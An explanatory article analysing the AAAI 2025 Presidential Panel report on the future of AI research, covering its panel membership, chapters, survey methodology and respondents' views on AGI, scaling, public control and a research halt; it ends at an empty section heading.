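# The AAAI 2025 Presidential Panel Report on the Future of AI Research

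## What is the AAAI report, and who wrote it?

The *AAAI 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research* is a report on where artificial intelligence (AI) research stands and where it is heading. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), an international scientific society, published it in March 2025. Twenty-five researchers wrote its 17 chapters with help from 15 outside contributors. The chapters also include results from a survey that 475 people answered.

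The report became known for its finding that 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means an AI system that matches or exceeds humans across most cognitive tasks, and researchers have no agreed test for it. The report also covers many other topics, from computer chips to geopolitics.

### AAAI and its presidential panels

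AAAI was founded in 1979 as the American Association for Artificial Intelligence and took its present name in 2007. Its first president was Allen Newell, and Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy soon followed. All three helped start AI as a discipline. AAAI describes itself as a nonprofit scientific society. It runs conferences, publishes a magazine and proceedings, awards grants, and advises the people who plan and fund research. Its 2026 conference in Singapore drew 10,000 people, according to *Collaborative AI Conversations* (2026), Association Adviser's interview with AAAI's executive director, Meredith Ellison.

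A presidential panel is a study that AAAI's president commissions from a group of researchers. An earlier one, in 2008–09, covered the long-term future of AI.

### Some terms

Much of the 2025 report depends on a contrast between two ways of building AI, large language models (LLMs) and symbolic AI. An LLM is a neural network, a program whose knowledge is stored in a vast number of numerical weights, and its developers train it on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. LLMs are the basis of systems such as ChatGPT and Claude. Symbolic AI uses explicit rules and logic instead. One of its successes is the SAT solver, a program that determines whether any assignment of "true" and "false" to the variables in a logical formula makes the whole formula true. Engineers use SAT solvers to check hardware and software designs, because sound formal reasoning guarantees that a conclusion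 follows from its premises. The reasoning chapter of AAAI (2025) distinguishes the two approaches by this guarantee, which LLMs lack despite their surprising ability at "plausible" reasoning.

Scaling means improving AI systems by adding computing power, data and model size rather than by changing the method. In *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research*, Jensen, Danks and colleagues (2025) quote the case for scaling made by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. By that formula, going from 10 units of resources to 100 produces the same gain as going from 100 to 1,000. The gains never stop, but each equal gain takes ten times as many added resources as the one before.

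Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what people want it to pursue. The panel uses the term slightly differently in two chapters. It means ensuring that AI systems help bring about futures that humans prefer in the chapter on ethics and safety, and, more narrowly, a user's ability to control a system and adjust its behaviour to the task in the chapter on evaluation.

### How the panel worked

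Francesca Rossi, a researcher at IBM, was AAAI's president from 2022 to 2025 and led the study. In her introduction to the report, she writes that she selected 24 experienced researchers, who accepted her invitation. Ellison, however, told Association Adviser that she and Rossi worked together on possible topics and panel members.

The panel worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025, mostly online. All the members joined a monthly call, each chapter's team held further calls, and the group met in person for a full day in January 2025. The members settled the structure and topics together and commented on one another's chapters. Rossi's introduction does not mention a vote on the text, so it is safer to read a chapter as the work of its chairs, with comments from colleagues, than as a statement all 25 members would endorse.

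The panel had 25 members, counting Rossi, who chaired it and invited the other 24. Published accounts differ on whether to count her. Smith (2025), in *Report on the future of AI research*, an announcement on the AI news site AIhub, gives 24 researchers with Rossi in the chair, while Underline's *The Future of AI Research*, the page for a later series of webinars, gives 25. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We’re on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* wrongly attributed the doubts about AGI to "a panel of hundreds" of researchers. The hundreds were survey respondents who did not write the report, and the 76% is a share of those respondents, not of the panel.

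### Who sat on it

Many of the members are known for their work on reasoning and symbolic methods. Christian Bessiere (University of Montpellier), Holger Hoos (RWTH Aachen and Leiden) and Subbarao Kambhampati (Arizona State) chaired the chapter on reasoning. Eugene Freuder (University College Cork) is a pioneer of constraint programming, in which a programmer states the conditions a solution must meet and the computer searches for one. Kenneth Forbus (Northwestern) works on reasoning by analogy, and Luc De Raedt (KU Leuven and Örebro) works on combining logic with machine learning.

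The roboticists included Rodney Brooks (MIT), Peter Stone and Joydeep Biswas (both University of Texas at Austin), and Alan Mackworth (University of British Columbia), an early advocate of robot soccer as a test for AI. Michael Wooldridge (Oxford) and Virginia Dignum (Umeå) had backgrounds in multi-agent systems, in which several AI programs cooperate, bargain or compete.

A smaller but prominent group of contributors focuses on AI safety. Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who has argued for years that highly capable AI could escape human control, chaired the chapter on ethics and safety with Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon. Yoshua Bengio of the Montreal institute Mila, a founder of modern deep learning and now one of the best-known voices on AI risk, contributed to the chapter on AGI but was not a panel member. Peter Norvig of Google, Russell's co-author on the field's standard textbook, and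 Besmira Nushi of Microsoft Research also contributed to that chapter.

Twenty of the 25 members gave only a university as their affiliation. The others were Rossi, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Hiroaki Kitano of Sony, Karen Myers of the research institute SRI International, and Stone, who divides his time between Texas and Sony. Industry had a larger share of the 15 outside contributors, five of whom came from Google, Microsoft or the chip maker Nvidia. Nobody on either list gave OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind as an affiliation. That is a gap in a study of where AI research is going, because so much of the work on the largest models happens inside those companies. Sixteen of the members worked in the United States and six in Europe, with one each in Canada, Japan and South Korea. No member or contributor listed a Chinese institution.

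Many of the panel's members had also held senior positions in AAAI. According to its list of past officers, eight had been president, including everyone who held the post between 2014 and 2025, and at least eight others had sat on its council. Wooldridge has since become president-elect, according to AAAI's current list of officers. The members have decades of experience in the field, including earlier periods when researchers promised too much. Many also built their careers on methods that have lost popularity because of LLMs. This background makes them unusually well placed to judge what LLMs lack, though they may also have a personal stake in that judgment.

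### The 17 chapters

| Chapter | Subject | Outside contributors |
|---|---|---|
| AI Reasoning | Drawing conclusions, by formal logic or with LLMs | None |
| AI Factuality & Trustworthiness | Keeping false statements out of AI output | None |
| AI Agents | Systems that act on a user's behalf, alone or with other agents | Yoav Shoham, Carles Sierra |
| AI Evaluation | Measuring performance, reliability and safety | None |
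| AI Ethics & Safety | Present harms and future risks | None |
| Embodied AI | Robots and other systems with a physical body | None |
| AI & Cognitive Science | Links between AI and the study of the human mind | Jonathan Gratch, John Laird |
| Hardware & AI | The chips and machines that AI runs on | Aditya Akella, Bill Dally, Norm Jouppi |
| AI for Social Good | Uses in health, education and disaster response | Fei Fang, Balaraman Ravindran, Pradeep Varakantham |
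| AI & Sustainability | Environmental uses, and AI's own energy consumption | Amy Luers |
| AI for Scientific Discovery | AI as a tool of research in other sciences | None |
| Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) | Systems with human-level abilities across many tasks | Yoshua Bengio, Peter Norvig, Besmira Nushi |
| AI Perception vs. Reality | The gap between public claims and actual abilities | None |
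| Diversity of AI Research Approaches | The case for pursuing several methods at once | None |
| Research Beyond the AI Research Community | Work with other disciplines and professions | Abeba Birhane |
| Role of Academia | What universities contribute to AI research | None |
| Geopolitical Aspects & Implications of AI | Competition and cooperation between states | None |

Each chapter opens with a short list of main takeaways, then covers the history of its topic, the current state and trends, and the open research challenges. It ends with a section called "Community Opinion", which summarises the survey responses on that topic.

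The chapter on reasoning is typical. Its history runs from Greek logic, through the medieval philosopher Ramon Lull, to the Logic Theorist, a 1950s program that Newell helped write. The section on current trends covers both LLMs and formal solvers. Most of the challenges are questions, some philosophical (what exactly is reasoning?) and some practical (can anyone trust what LLMs do when they are said to reason?). The last page gives the survey results, along with the chapter chairs' interpretation. Only 37.4% of respondents thought that a process must guarantee correct results to count as reasoning. The chairs take this as a sign of the recent focus on generative AI, and suggest that the field may need to communicate the importance of formal methods better. Another reader could take the same figure to mean that most researchers accept a looser definition of reasoning. The "Community Opinion"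 pages therefore need to be read with some care, since the people interpreting the answers are specialists with views on the question.

Most chapters are four pages long, including a title page and a survey page; the one on AGI is six. The chapter on agents, for example, covers some 35 years of research in about two pages of text and cites three works. That chapter was written in late 2024, and the factuality chapter reports test scores as of December 2024, so the report describes AI as it stood around the start of 2025.

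### Whose opinions, and for which readers

The report includes, on a separate page, a one-sentence disclaimer that the findings are the opinions of the panel members and do not represent those of "their institutions or companies". Horvitz was therefore not speaking for Microsoft, nor Rossi for IBM. The disclaimer does not mention AAAI itself. Under AAAI's bylaws, the society is governed by an Executive Council of the officers, twelve councilors elected by the members, and the chairs of six committees. The panel, which the president picked, is a different kind of body. AAAI published the report under its own name and still features it on its website, but that does not make each judgement in it an official position of the society, let alone the view of its several thousand members.

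Rossi hoped primarily that AI researchers would find the report useful, but she and her colleagues deliberately kept it non-technical so that experts in other disciplines, policy makers, funding agencies, journalists and the general public could read it too. Ellison told Association Adviser that AI was again a hot topic in the media, so it seemed a good time to point out how much research remained to be done. A scientific society has an interest in saying so. The claim may still be true, but emphasizing unsolved problems was part of the report's purpose and not only a conclusion the panel reached.

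### The webinars and a parallel study

AAAI followed the report with a series of video discussions, each on one chapter. AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025) presented the first in December 2025, in which Hoos, Horvitz and Russell discussed AGI, with Rossi as moderator. Later discussions included people from outside the panel. In January, Smith (2026), in *AAAI presidential panel*, reported on the second, in which Brooks, Dietterich and Stone discussed perception and reality with Gary Marcus of New York University, a persistent critic of companies' claims about LLMs. In June, Smith (2026), in *AAAI presidential panel*, listed the speakers in the fifth, on agents, as Wooldridge, Atoosa Kasirzadeh of Carnegie Mellon and Kartik Talamadupula of Oracle. In May 2026, Ellison called the report unfinished and said that AAAI planned to add chapters in the coming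 months.

While Rossi's panel was finishing, the Computing Community Consortium, part of the Computing Research Association in the United States, set up a task force on a narrower question: what might come after the current era of neural networks and LLMs. Its white paper, by Jensen and colleagues, appeared in July 2025. The task force wanted research programmes that were possible, though not necessarily likely, and that named a means as well as an end, because it thought people often say what AI should be able to do but seldom how to get there. It described six: neuro-symbolic AI, which joins neural networks to symbolic methods; neuromorphic AI, which runs on hardware modelled on nerve tissue; embodied AI; multi-agent AI; human-centered AI, which designs systems to work with people rather than replace them; and quantum AI.

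The panel wanted to correct the impression that "AI is done, except for the scaling," and it argued from history. Symbolic processing, knowledge-based systems and statistical machine learning each looked like the final form of AI in its day, and each gave way to something that built on it.

Jensen and colleagues call their study complementary to AAAI's, and Rossi said the same at one of their meetings. The two documents agree on a good deal, including doubts that the current approach will be enough on its own. But the task force first consulted AAAI Fellows, researchers whom the society has honoured, during and just after the AAAI conference in February and March 2025. Because both documents reflect the opinion of the same community at about the same time, their agreement is not independent confirmation.

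## Whom does the survey speak for?

The AAAI survey reliably records what its 475 respondents thought, but they chose which topics to answer, so the results on most topics reflect the views of only some of them. AAAI has also published too little about how it found the respondents to show that they resemble AI researchers in general. Both limitations affect the finding that 76% doubted that scaling would produce AGI. The press reported that figure as a share of all 475 respondents, but probably fewer people answered the question.

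### The respondents

In her introduction to the AAAI report, Rossi writes that the panel wanted the opinion of the entire AAAI community. AAAI's office staff prepared and sent out the survey. About 20% of respondents were students (roughly 95 people). Academia was the main affiliation for 67% (about 318) and corporate research for 19% (about 90). North America accounted for 53% of respondents, Asia 20% and Europe 19%, which leaves fewer than 40 people from the rest of the world. The vast majority listed AI as a primary field, though some also named others, such as medicine, philosophy or economics.

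Journalists described this group in several ways. Smith called them "475 AI researchers", though some were students. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* called them "industry experts", although academics outnumbered corporate researchers by more than three to one. The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, is a claim about the whole field. The survey can support that claim only if the respondents are similar to the researchers who did not take part.

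### What AAAI has not published

A reader judging that similarity would want to know whom AAAI invited, what share replied, when they replied and exactly what they were asked. Rossi's introduction includes none of this, and AAAI does not appear to have published it elsewhere.

The best evidence on who was invited comes from Jensen and colleagues, who write that AAAI gathered the data from its members. They may have learned this from Rossi, who took part in one of their discussions. But "the AAAI community" could also include people who attend the society's conferences without being members.

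The response rate is therefore guesswork. If all of AAAI's several thousand members and nobody else received an invitation, 475 replies would be roughly one in ten. Low rates are common in surveys of this kind. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which defends that research group's own surveys of AI researchers, gives a response rate of 15% for the group's 2023 survey and 4% for a more recent one by O'Donovan and colleagues. A low rate leaves more room for error if the people who reply think differently from those who don't, though it does not by itself make a result wrong.

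The survey must have taken place after the panel began work in summer 2024 and before Rossi announced the finished report at AAAI's conference in early 2025. Several months can make a difference in AI. For example, the chapter on reasoning cites a January 2025 paper on DeepSeek's reasoning model, which nobody who answered in the autumn could have read.

The chapters quote or paraphrase many of the questions, but that doesn't replace the full questionnaire, with its answer options and question order. The wording can matter a good deal. In *AI Perception vs. Reality*, the chapter that Rodney Brooks chaired, one question about the gap between public perception and actual AI capabilities reads, "In what way is the mismatch hindering AI research?" This assumes that the mismatch is a hindrance. The chapter then adds up three answers that each named a kind of harm and reports that 90% of respondents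 agreed that the mismatch was hindering research. It does not say what other answers people could have picked.

The same page reports 59% support for a public repository of predictions about AI, but its breakdown of 40% who agreed and 29% who strongly agreed adds up to 69%. Without the underlying data, nobody outside AAAI can tell which number is wrong.

### Respondents chose their topics

The survey had a set of questions for each theme, and respondents chose which sets to answer. Three chapters report the share of respondents who answered their set. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, 36% those on perception and reality, and 31% those on embodied AI.

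The chapters on agents and on ethics and safety do not give a share, but readers can work one out because a percentage with two decimal places limits the possible sizes of the group behind it. The ethics chapter, for example, reports a figure of 49.38%. A group of 100 people could not produce that figure, since the nearest possible results are 49% and 50%. In a group of 160, 79 people make up 49.375%, which rounds to 49.38%.

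The other ethics figures also suggest a group of 160. Out of 160 people, 67.5% is 108, 58.75% is 94, 71.88% is 115, 55.63% is 89 and 76.25% is 122. Ten of the chapter's twelve percentages correspond to a whole number of people out of 160. The remaining two, 57.86% and 85.5%, fit a group of 159, possibly because one person skipped those questions.

Of the group sizes up to 475, only 160 and 320 fit all ten figures. A group of 320 is very unlikely, because each of the ten counts would have to be even. If odd and even counts are equally likely, the chance of that is about one in a thousand.

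The same method gives 167 people for the chapter on agents, where 29.34% is 49 people, 68.86% is 115 and 54.49% is 91. Eight of the chapter's nine percentages fit a total of 167, and the ninth, 42.33%, fits 163.

These group sizes are inferences from the published percentages, and AAAI has not confirmed them. They can be checked against the reasoning chapter, which gives its share of the 475 respondents as slightly over 55%, or about 262 people. Most of that chapter's percentages match whole numbers of people out of 262.

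| Theme | Share of the 475 | Number of people | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Slightly over 55% | About 262 | Share stated in the chapter |
| Perception vs. reality | 36% | About 171 | Share stated in the chapter |
| Agents | About 35% | 167 | Inferred from percentages |
| Ethics and safety | About 34% | 160 | Inferred from percentages |
| Embodied AI | 31% | About 147 | Share stated in the chapter |

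On four of these five themes, then, only about a third of the sample answered.

People tend to choose subjects they already care about, which makes some of the results hard to interpret. In the embodied AI chapter, for example, 74% of those who answered said the theme was at least somewhat relevant to their own research. Alan Mackworth, who chaired the chapter, warns readers to keep this self-selection bias in mind but still calls the figure significant. It is weak evidence about the field, because the share among all 475 respondents could be anywhere from 23%, if nobody who skipped the theme considered it relevant, to 92%, if everyone who skipped it did.

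Brooks's chapter includes the same warning. The factuality chapter does not, and it attributes its results to "the AAAI community" without giving the number of respondents.

Answers from part of a sample can still represent the whole sample. AI Impacts also put most of its questions to only 5% to 50% of its respondents, but it assigned the questions at random, so each smaller group was a fair sample of everyone who took the survey. On average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. AAAI's respondents chose themes by interest, so their answers on a theme cannot represent the views of those who skipped it.

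### How many people answered the AGI question?

Gizmodo reported the headline result as "76% of 475 respondents". TechSpot and Live Science also presented it as a share of all 475. Teun van der Weij gave the 76% alongside the sample size in a short LessWrong forum post, without mentioning that the themes were optional.

The number 475 comes from Rossi's introduction and applies to the whole survey. The introduction gives no separate count for AGI. The method that worked for ethics and agents can't be used here, because the AGI results that TechSpot lists (76%, 77%, 23%, 82% and 70%) are all whole percentages, which any group of 100 or more people could produce.

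If the AGI theme drew about as many respondents as the five in the table, between 147 and 262 people answered the question, and the 76% represents roughly 112 to 199 of them. If all 475 respondents answered, it represents 361. The theme may have been one of the more popular ones because AGI gets so much attention, but this is a guess. Until AAAI publishes the count, the accurate wording is "76% of those who answered the question".

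Gizmodo also used the wrong denominator for a figure from Brooks's chapter. It reported that 90% of respondents thought hype was hindering research and that 74% "of that number" said hype was driving the field's direction. The 74% is a share of everyone who answered the question and one of the three figures that add up to the 90%.

### Why self-selection matters more than sample size

A smaller group makes a result only somewhat less precise. For a random sample, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share who gave an answer and n is the number of people who responded. With p at 0.76, the margin is about 4 percentage points for 475 people and about 7 for 160. The true figure would probably lie between 72% and 80% in the first case and between 69% and 83% in the second. Both ranges show a large majority, so the headline finding would hold even with 160 respondents.

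The formula assumes, however, that respondents were selected at random. In the AAAI survey, people chose whether to take part and then which themes to answer. If people who doubted scaling were more likely to answer, the result is too high, and the margin of error does not account for this.

Suppose 610 of 1,000 researchers, or 61%, doubt that scaling will produce AGI. If 20% of the doubters and 10% of the other 390 answer the question, the survey gets 122 responses from doubters and 39 from everyone else. Doubters then make up 76% of the 161 responses. That is 15 points too high, about twice the margin of error for a sample of that size. Inviting ten times as many researchers would shrink the margin of error but not the 15-point gap.

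The bias could also run the other way. If doubters had been half as likely to answer as everyone else, a result of 76% would mean that about 86% of researchers were doubtful. It is hard to say which direction is more plausible, because people who expect AGI soon and people who are tired of hearing about it both have an obvious reason to pick the AGI theme.

If doubters were not actually a majority of researchers in AAAI's circle, they must have been more than three times as likely to answer the survey as other researchers. That difference is large but not impossible after two rounds of self-selection. It is therefore much safer to conclude that most of these researchers had doubts than that 76% of them did.

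Some evidence suggests that opinions affect who answers surveys about AI. Thomas Dietterich, a former AAAI president who later sat on the panel, declined to take AI Impacts' 2023 survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of them reflected the perspective of people who expect an AI catastrophe. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she generally doesn't answer requests for extra work from strangers. She suspected that such surveys attract more junior researchers, because they have less email to deal with and are keen to be heard.

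These are two anecdotes about a different survey. AI Impacts studied the problem more systematically by collecting demographic details on many people who had not responded. Women took part at about two-thirds of the overall rate, and their answers differed somewhat from men's. AI Impacts concluded that the effect on its results was small, partly because women were only about a tenth of the researchers it had contacted. AAAI has not published a similar comparison, so the size of the effect in its own survey is unknown.

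### Who may be missing

Academics made up two-thirds of the sample. That may be about right for AAAI's membership, but it is probably too many for the field as a whole. Rossi writes that more and more AI researchers work in companies, where they have easier access to the necessary hardware.

The published figures do not separate out staff of the leading AI companies, the most important group to know about. The 90 or so corporate researchers could have worked anywhere from OpenAI to a bank. If a third of them answered the AGI theme, that would be about 30 people. Researchers at the leading companies see results from new models first, so their opinions on scaling are unusually well informed. But their employers have invested heavily in scaling, which biases them in its favor. A sample with few of these researchers has less inside knowledge and less of this bias.

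Some of the results suggest that the survey attracted too many specialists in symbolic AI, who have professional reasons to doubt LLMs. More respondents answered the questions on reasoning, a traditional strength of symbolic AI, than those on any other theme in the table. Of those who answered, 61.8% thought symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of what is needed for human-level reasoning.

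Other results count against the idea. Most of the same group did not insist on guaranteed results, the main selling point of symbolic methods. LLMs were the most common technique among respondents to the agents theme. In the factuality theme, the most popular of six approaches was research on new neural network architectures, which 73% rated important or very important. One would expect this from people who want to improve neural networks, not reject them. The respondents seem to have been a mixed group with considerable sympathy for symbolic methods, but the introduction does not break them down by the methods they use.

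Geography may matter as well. More than half of the respondents were in North America, and the figure for Asia does not show how many were in China. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia were less likely than average to reply, and those who did reply expected highly capable AI to arrive sooner. If AAAI's survey missed similar people, it may have overstated the doubts about AGI. The two surveys had different questions, though, and a researcher can expect AGI soon without believing that scaling will be enough to produce it.

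AAAI could settle some of these questions without another survey. It knows its respondents' affiliations and regions, so it could publish the answers to the AGI question separately for academics and corporate researchers, and for each region.

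## What does the report say about artificial general intelligence and whether to pursue it?

Most people who answered the survey's AGI questions wanted AGI research to continue, but they did not want it to be the field's first priority or private companies to keep control of the result. The panel described AGI as a goal that researchers had yet to define and listed several human abilities that AI systems lacked at the start of 2025.

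### No agreed definition

The field lacked an agreed test for AGI. It also had no formal definition of the term, according to The Decoder's account of the study. Rossi, who works for IBM, told Brodsky in the IBM article *Beyond big models* that different people mean different things by it. The definitions in *AGI*, a briefing by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, show how widely those meanings differ.

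| Origin | What would count as AGI |
|---|---|
| Mark Gubrud, 1997 | Systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can do essentially any industrial or military job that would otherwise need human intelligence |
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | Highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work |
| Google DeepMind, 2023 | Five levels, from "Emerging" (equal to an unskilled person at non-physical tasks) to "Superhuman" (better than every skilled person) |
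| Microsoft and OpenAI, reported in 2024 | $100 billion in profits |
| Satya Nadella, head of Microsoft, 2025 | Growth of 10% in the world economy |
| METR | Automation of the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including projects that take months |

A system can be AGI by one of these definitions but not by another. METR writes that ChatGPT and Gemini already counted as "Emerging AGI" on DeepMind's scale, although neither could carry out an expert's months-long project. A company could conceivably earn $100 billion from software that cannot plan a week ahead, and it might earn nothing from a system that could do any office job if it gave that system away.

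Comparing AI with people doesn't remove the difficulty. ELLIS Alicante's *AI researchers doubt current models will lead to achieving human intelligence* (2025) points out that the threshold of human intelligence is itself hard to define. Abilities also don't improve together. Rossi told Brodsky that some models could solve Olympiad mathematics problems at gold-medal level and still fail at arithmetic that a schoolchild could do. A single pass mark for "human level" would misdescribe such a model whether it passed or failed.

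Unless the survey questionnaire included a definition of AGI, respondents had to use their own. Two people could then both oppose a halt to AGI research but disagree completely about which projects a halt would stop.

### What AI systems lacked in early 2025

According to The Decoder, the panel found that AI systems struggled to plan far ahead, could not learn continuously, and had no structured episodic memory (memory of particular events). They were also weak at reasoning about causes and dealing with the physical world, despite great progress with speech and images. The panel knew about reasoning models, which are LLMs that use extra computing power to work through a problem before answering, but thought these gaps remained.

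Long plans are difficult partly because errors accumulate. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot correct its mistakes will complete a 10-step task about 90% of the time, but a 100-step task only about 37% of the time. Systems could plan better by making fewer errors or by noticing and correcting them.

Continuous learning is a problem for LLMs because their weights normally stay fixed after training. A model can use a fact that somebody types into a conversation, but the fact does not become part of its weights, so it is unavailable in the next conversation unless another program stores it and supplies it again. Developers can train the model further on new documents, which is called fine-tuning, but this happens separately from the model's normal use.

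Other chapters of the AAAI report help explain the remaining gaps. Henry Kautz, who chaired the chapter on factuality, describes LLM memory as reconstructive. The model rebuilds a memory from scattered pieces of information instead of looking it up in a fixed store. This may make it hard for the model to separate what was in its training data from what merely sounds likely.

In the embodied AI chapter, Mackworth argues that a system which only reads text or watches video usually learns correlations rather than causes. For example, barometers fall before storms, so a passive observer could conclude that falling barometers bring storms. Someone who pushes the needle down and sees that the weather stays fine learns that they don't. An AI system with a body can run this kind of test, so Mackworth thinks a body is enough to make causal learning possible, though not strictly necessary.

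He wrote that, despite these gaps, researchers might already have "some (or most?)" of the building blocks for a robot with human-level performance across many tasks, and that he saw no intrinsic obstacle so far.

It is also unclear whether AGI needs all of these abilities. OpenAI's definition concerns only the work that a system can do, so a machine without human-like memory would qualify if it could do most jobs better than people. The panel's list is more persuasive to those who think the human mind is the right model for general intelligence. For everyone else, each item is a guess about what good performance will require.

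### Benefits, and whether they need AGI

The panel expected faster science to be among the main benefits of AGI. Its example, according to The Decoder, was AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. METR says AGI could also bring gains in medicine, education and energy technology, because it would greatly increase the intellectual work available for those problems. METR's briefing includes risks too, from biological weapons to loss of control.

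AlphaFold is an odd example to use in support of AGI, because it is a specialized system and shows how much AI can do for a science without being general. The argument for AGI depends on the further claim that a general system could do the same for many fields, including those where nobody has the data or money to build a specialized program. That may be true, but a researcher could just as well conclude that the world needs more systems like AlphaFold. This is one reason why people who are equally keen on AI's benefits can disagree about making AGI the goal.

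### Risk and benefit before AGI

Van der Weij reports that 77% of survey respondents gave priority to designing AI systems with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile", and 23% to pursuing AGI directly.

These options are compatible, but respondents had to pick one. A researcher might want to build AGI and also believe that its benefits would justify its risks. Nearly everyone wants systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, while many people dispute the aim of building AGI, so a large majority for such systems was likely whatever respondents thought of AGI. The result therefore does not show that 77% of respondents oppose AGI.

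RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) describes the majority as advocates of a more cautious approach who emphasise safety and ethics. Some surely were, but others may have thought AGI too vague or too distant to work towards, a judgement about research strategy that has little to do with danger.

Van der Weij's more modest conclusion, that there was no consensus on AGI as the primary goal, is well supported. Several leading companies have said they intend to build AGI, but fewer than a quarter of these respondents chose it over the alternative.

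The position paper *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) argues that talk of AGI makes six existing problems worse. One is an "illusion of consensus", in which people share a word and assume they also share an aim. Another is the presumption that the choice of a research goal is neutral, when it depends on what people value. Two others are bad science and a "goal lottery". The paper recommends that researchers name specific scientific, engineering and social goals, and accept that several can be worth pursuing at once.

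Someone could accept this argument without believing that AGI is dangerous or impossible, and could still expect it to arrive, perhaps as a by-product of work on narrower goals. The argument fits the 77% result well, but so do the other explanations, and the survey does not distinguish between them. Rossi's own view was more conditional. She told Brodsky that if AGI implied replacing people, then AI should augment human intelligence instead.

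### In public hands

The Decoder reports that 82% of respondents believed AGI systems developed by private companies should be "publicly controlled". This is the largest of the three majorities on policy, and probably the hardest to interpret.

Public control differs from public ownership. A government can control a privately owned nuclear power station through licences and inspections while the owners keep the profits. Public ownership would normally mean seizing the system from the company, or at least buying it. "Publicly owned" is also ambiguous, because Americans use the phrase for a company whose shares trade on a stock exchange. A respondent who wanted strict licensing and one who wanted nationalisation might both have agreed with the statement.

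The result also doesn't show which public the respondents had in mind. An American who wanted the US government to take charge of AGI and a Chinese researcher who wanted the Chinese government to do so would have given the same answer, though each might strongly object to the other's plan. Respondents could also have meant an international body.

People can also support public control for reasons other than safety. Supporters of public ownership often argue that AI systems learn from what humanity as a whole has written, so everyone has some claim to the proceeds. The panel seems to have had this in mind too, since its summary of the AGI answers mentions "benefit-sharing".

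The 82% support for public ownership of AGI warrants some caution. Of those who answered the ethics theme, 60.62% chose regulation as a key strategy for AI safety, according to AAAI's report. Public ownership would go much further than most regulation, so it is surprising that it drew more support. The respondents were not all the same people, and the questions took different forms. But many researchers may find it easier to endorse drastic measures for a hypothetical system than rules that would apply to their own work now.

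### Against a halt

70% of respondents opposed halting AGI research until AGI could be made fully safe and controllable. Press accounts differ on how strict this condition was. The Decoder describes it as having "safety mechanisms" in place, while RTInsights refers to methods for fully controlling the systems.

A laboratory could install some safety mechanisms within months, but full control is a much higher standard, and it is hard to see how anyone could prove that a system met it in every situation. If the condition could never be met, the halt would be permanent. Someone who would support a two-year pause, or a pause until systems passed a particular test, could therefore have been among the 70% who opposed the halt.

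The ethics chapter cites the March 2023 pause letter, which contained a different request. In it, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce risks from powerful technologies, asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. A respondent could support that request and oppose the AAAI proposal, or the reverse, so the 70% figure does not measure opinion of the letter.

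It is also unclear what the halt would cover. Transpolitica's *To AGI or not AGI?*, an essay that is not about the AAAI survey, argues that nobody knows which changes to an existing system would turn it into AGI, and that almost any improvement to AI might bring AGI closer. A ban would have to stop nearly all projects to improve AI or else leave room for developers to say that theirs was not AGI research. The essay proposes instead that every increase in effort on AI's capabilities should come with a matching effort on safety. This would avoid having to define AGI, though regulators would still need to decide what counted as safety work.

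According to RTInsights, the majority either did not support a halt or believed that nobody could enforce one. These positions are quite different, because someone who thinks a halt would be desirable but unenforceable might support one if governments found a way to monitor large computing centres, unlike someone who thinks AGI research should continue in any case. RTInsights gives no figures for the two groups.

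The American public answered a similar question very differently. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute (2025), just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause on the development of advanced AI until it was proved safe. The institute has an interest in the result, and "proved safe" may sound more reasonable than "fully controlled". Nearly three-quarters of adults favoured slow and heavily regulated development, so more than a third must have supported both that and an immediate pause.

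Different expectations about when AGI will arrive may explain part of the gap. In the same polling, the Future of Life Institute found that 49% of Americans expected AI at the level of human experts within two years. Most of AAAI's respondents doubted that current methods would lead to AGI. If AGI seems far away, a halt has immediate drawbacks and little immediate benefit.

### Do the answers fit together?

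The three results are consistent. A researcher can think AGI should not be the main goal, want a public body to take charge of it if a company builds it, and still oppose a ban on studying it.

The published totals do not show whether most respondents held all three views. If the same people answered each question, the share who did could be anywhere from 29% to 70%. Of the respondents, 23% did not put risk and benefit first, 18% did not back public control, and 30% did not oppose a halt. If these were all different people, they add up to 71%, leaving 29% who held all three views. If the groups overlapped as much as possible, the share would be 70%.

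Most respondents who put an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of the direct pursuit of AGI also opposed halting AGI research until full control was possible. Of all respondents, 70% opposed a halt, and the 23% who favoured pursuing AGI directly can account for at most 23 of those percentage points. The other 47 must have come from the 77% who put risk and benefit first, so at least 61% of that group (47 out of 77) opposed a halt.

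In a summary quoted by Gizmodo, the panel says the answers show a "cautious yet forward-moving" approach, which fairly describes the totals. In the same sentence, the panel also says AI researchers prefer gradual innovation and collaboration "rather than a race toward AGI", but none of the published AGI results measures opinions on speed or collaboration. That respondents chose risk and benefit over direct pursuit of AGI is at best indirect evidence that they want to go slowly.

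Another survey of AI researchers did ask how fast AI should be developed. Tech Brew (2025) reports that four in ten said it should not be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% said it should. Those who considered AGI inevitable were more likely to favour fast development. More researchers opposed fast development than supported it, which agrees with the panel's summary, but neither side had a majority.

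### How each side can read the result

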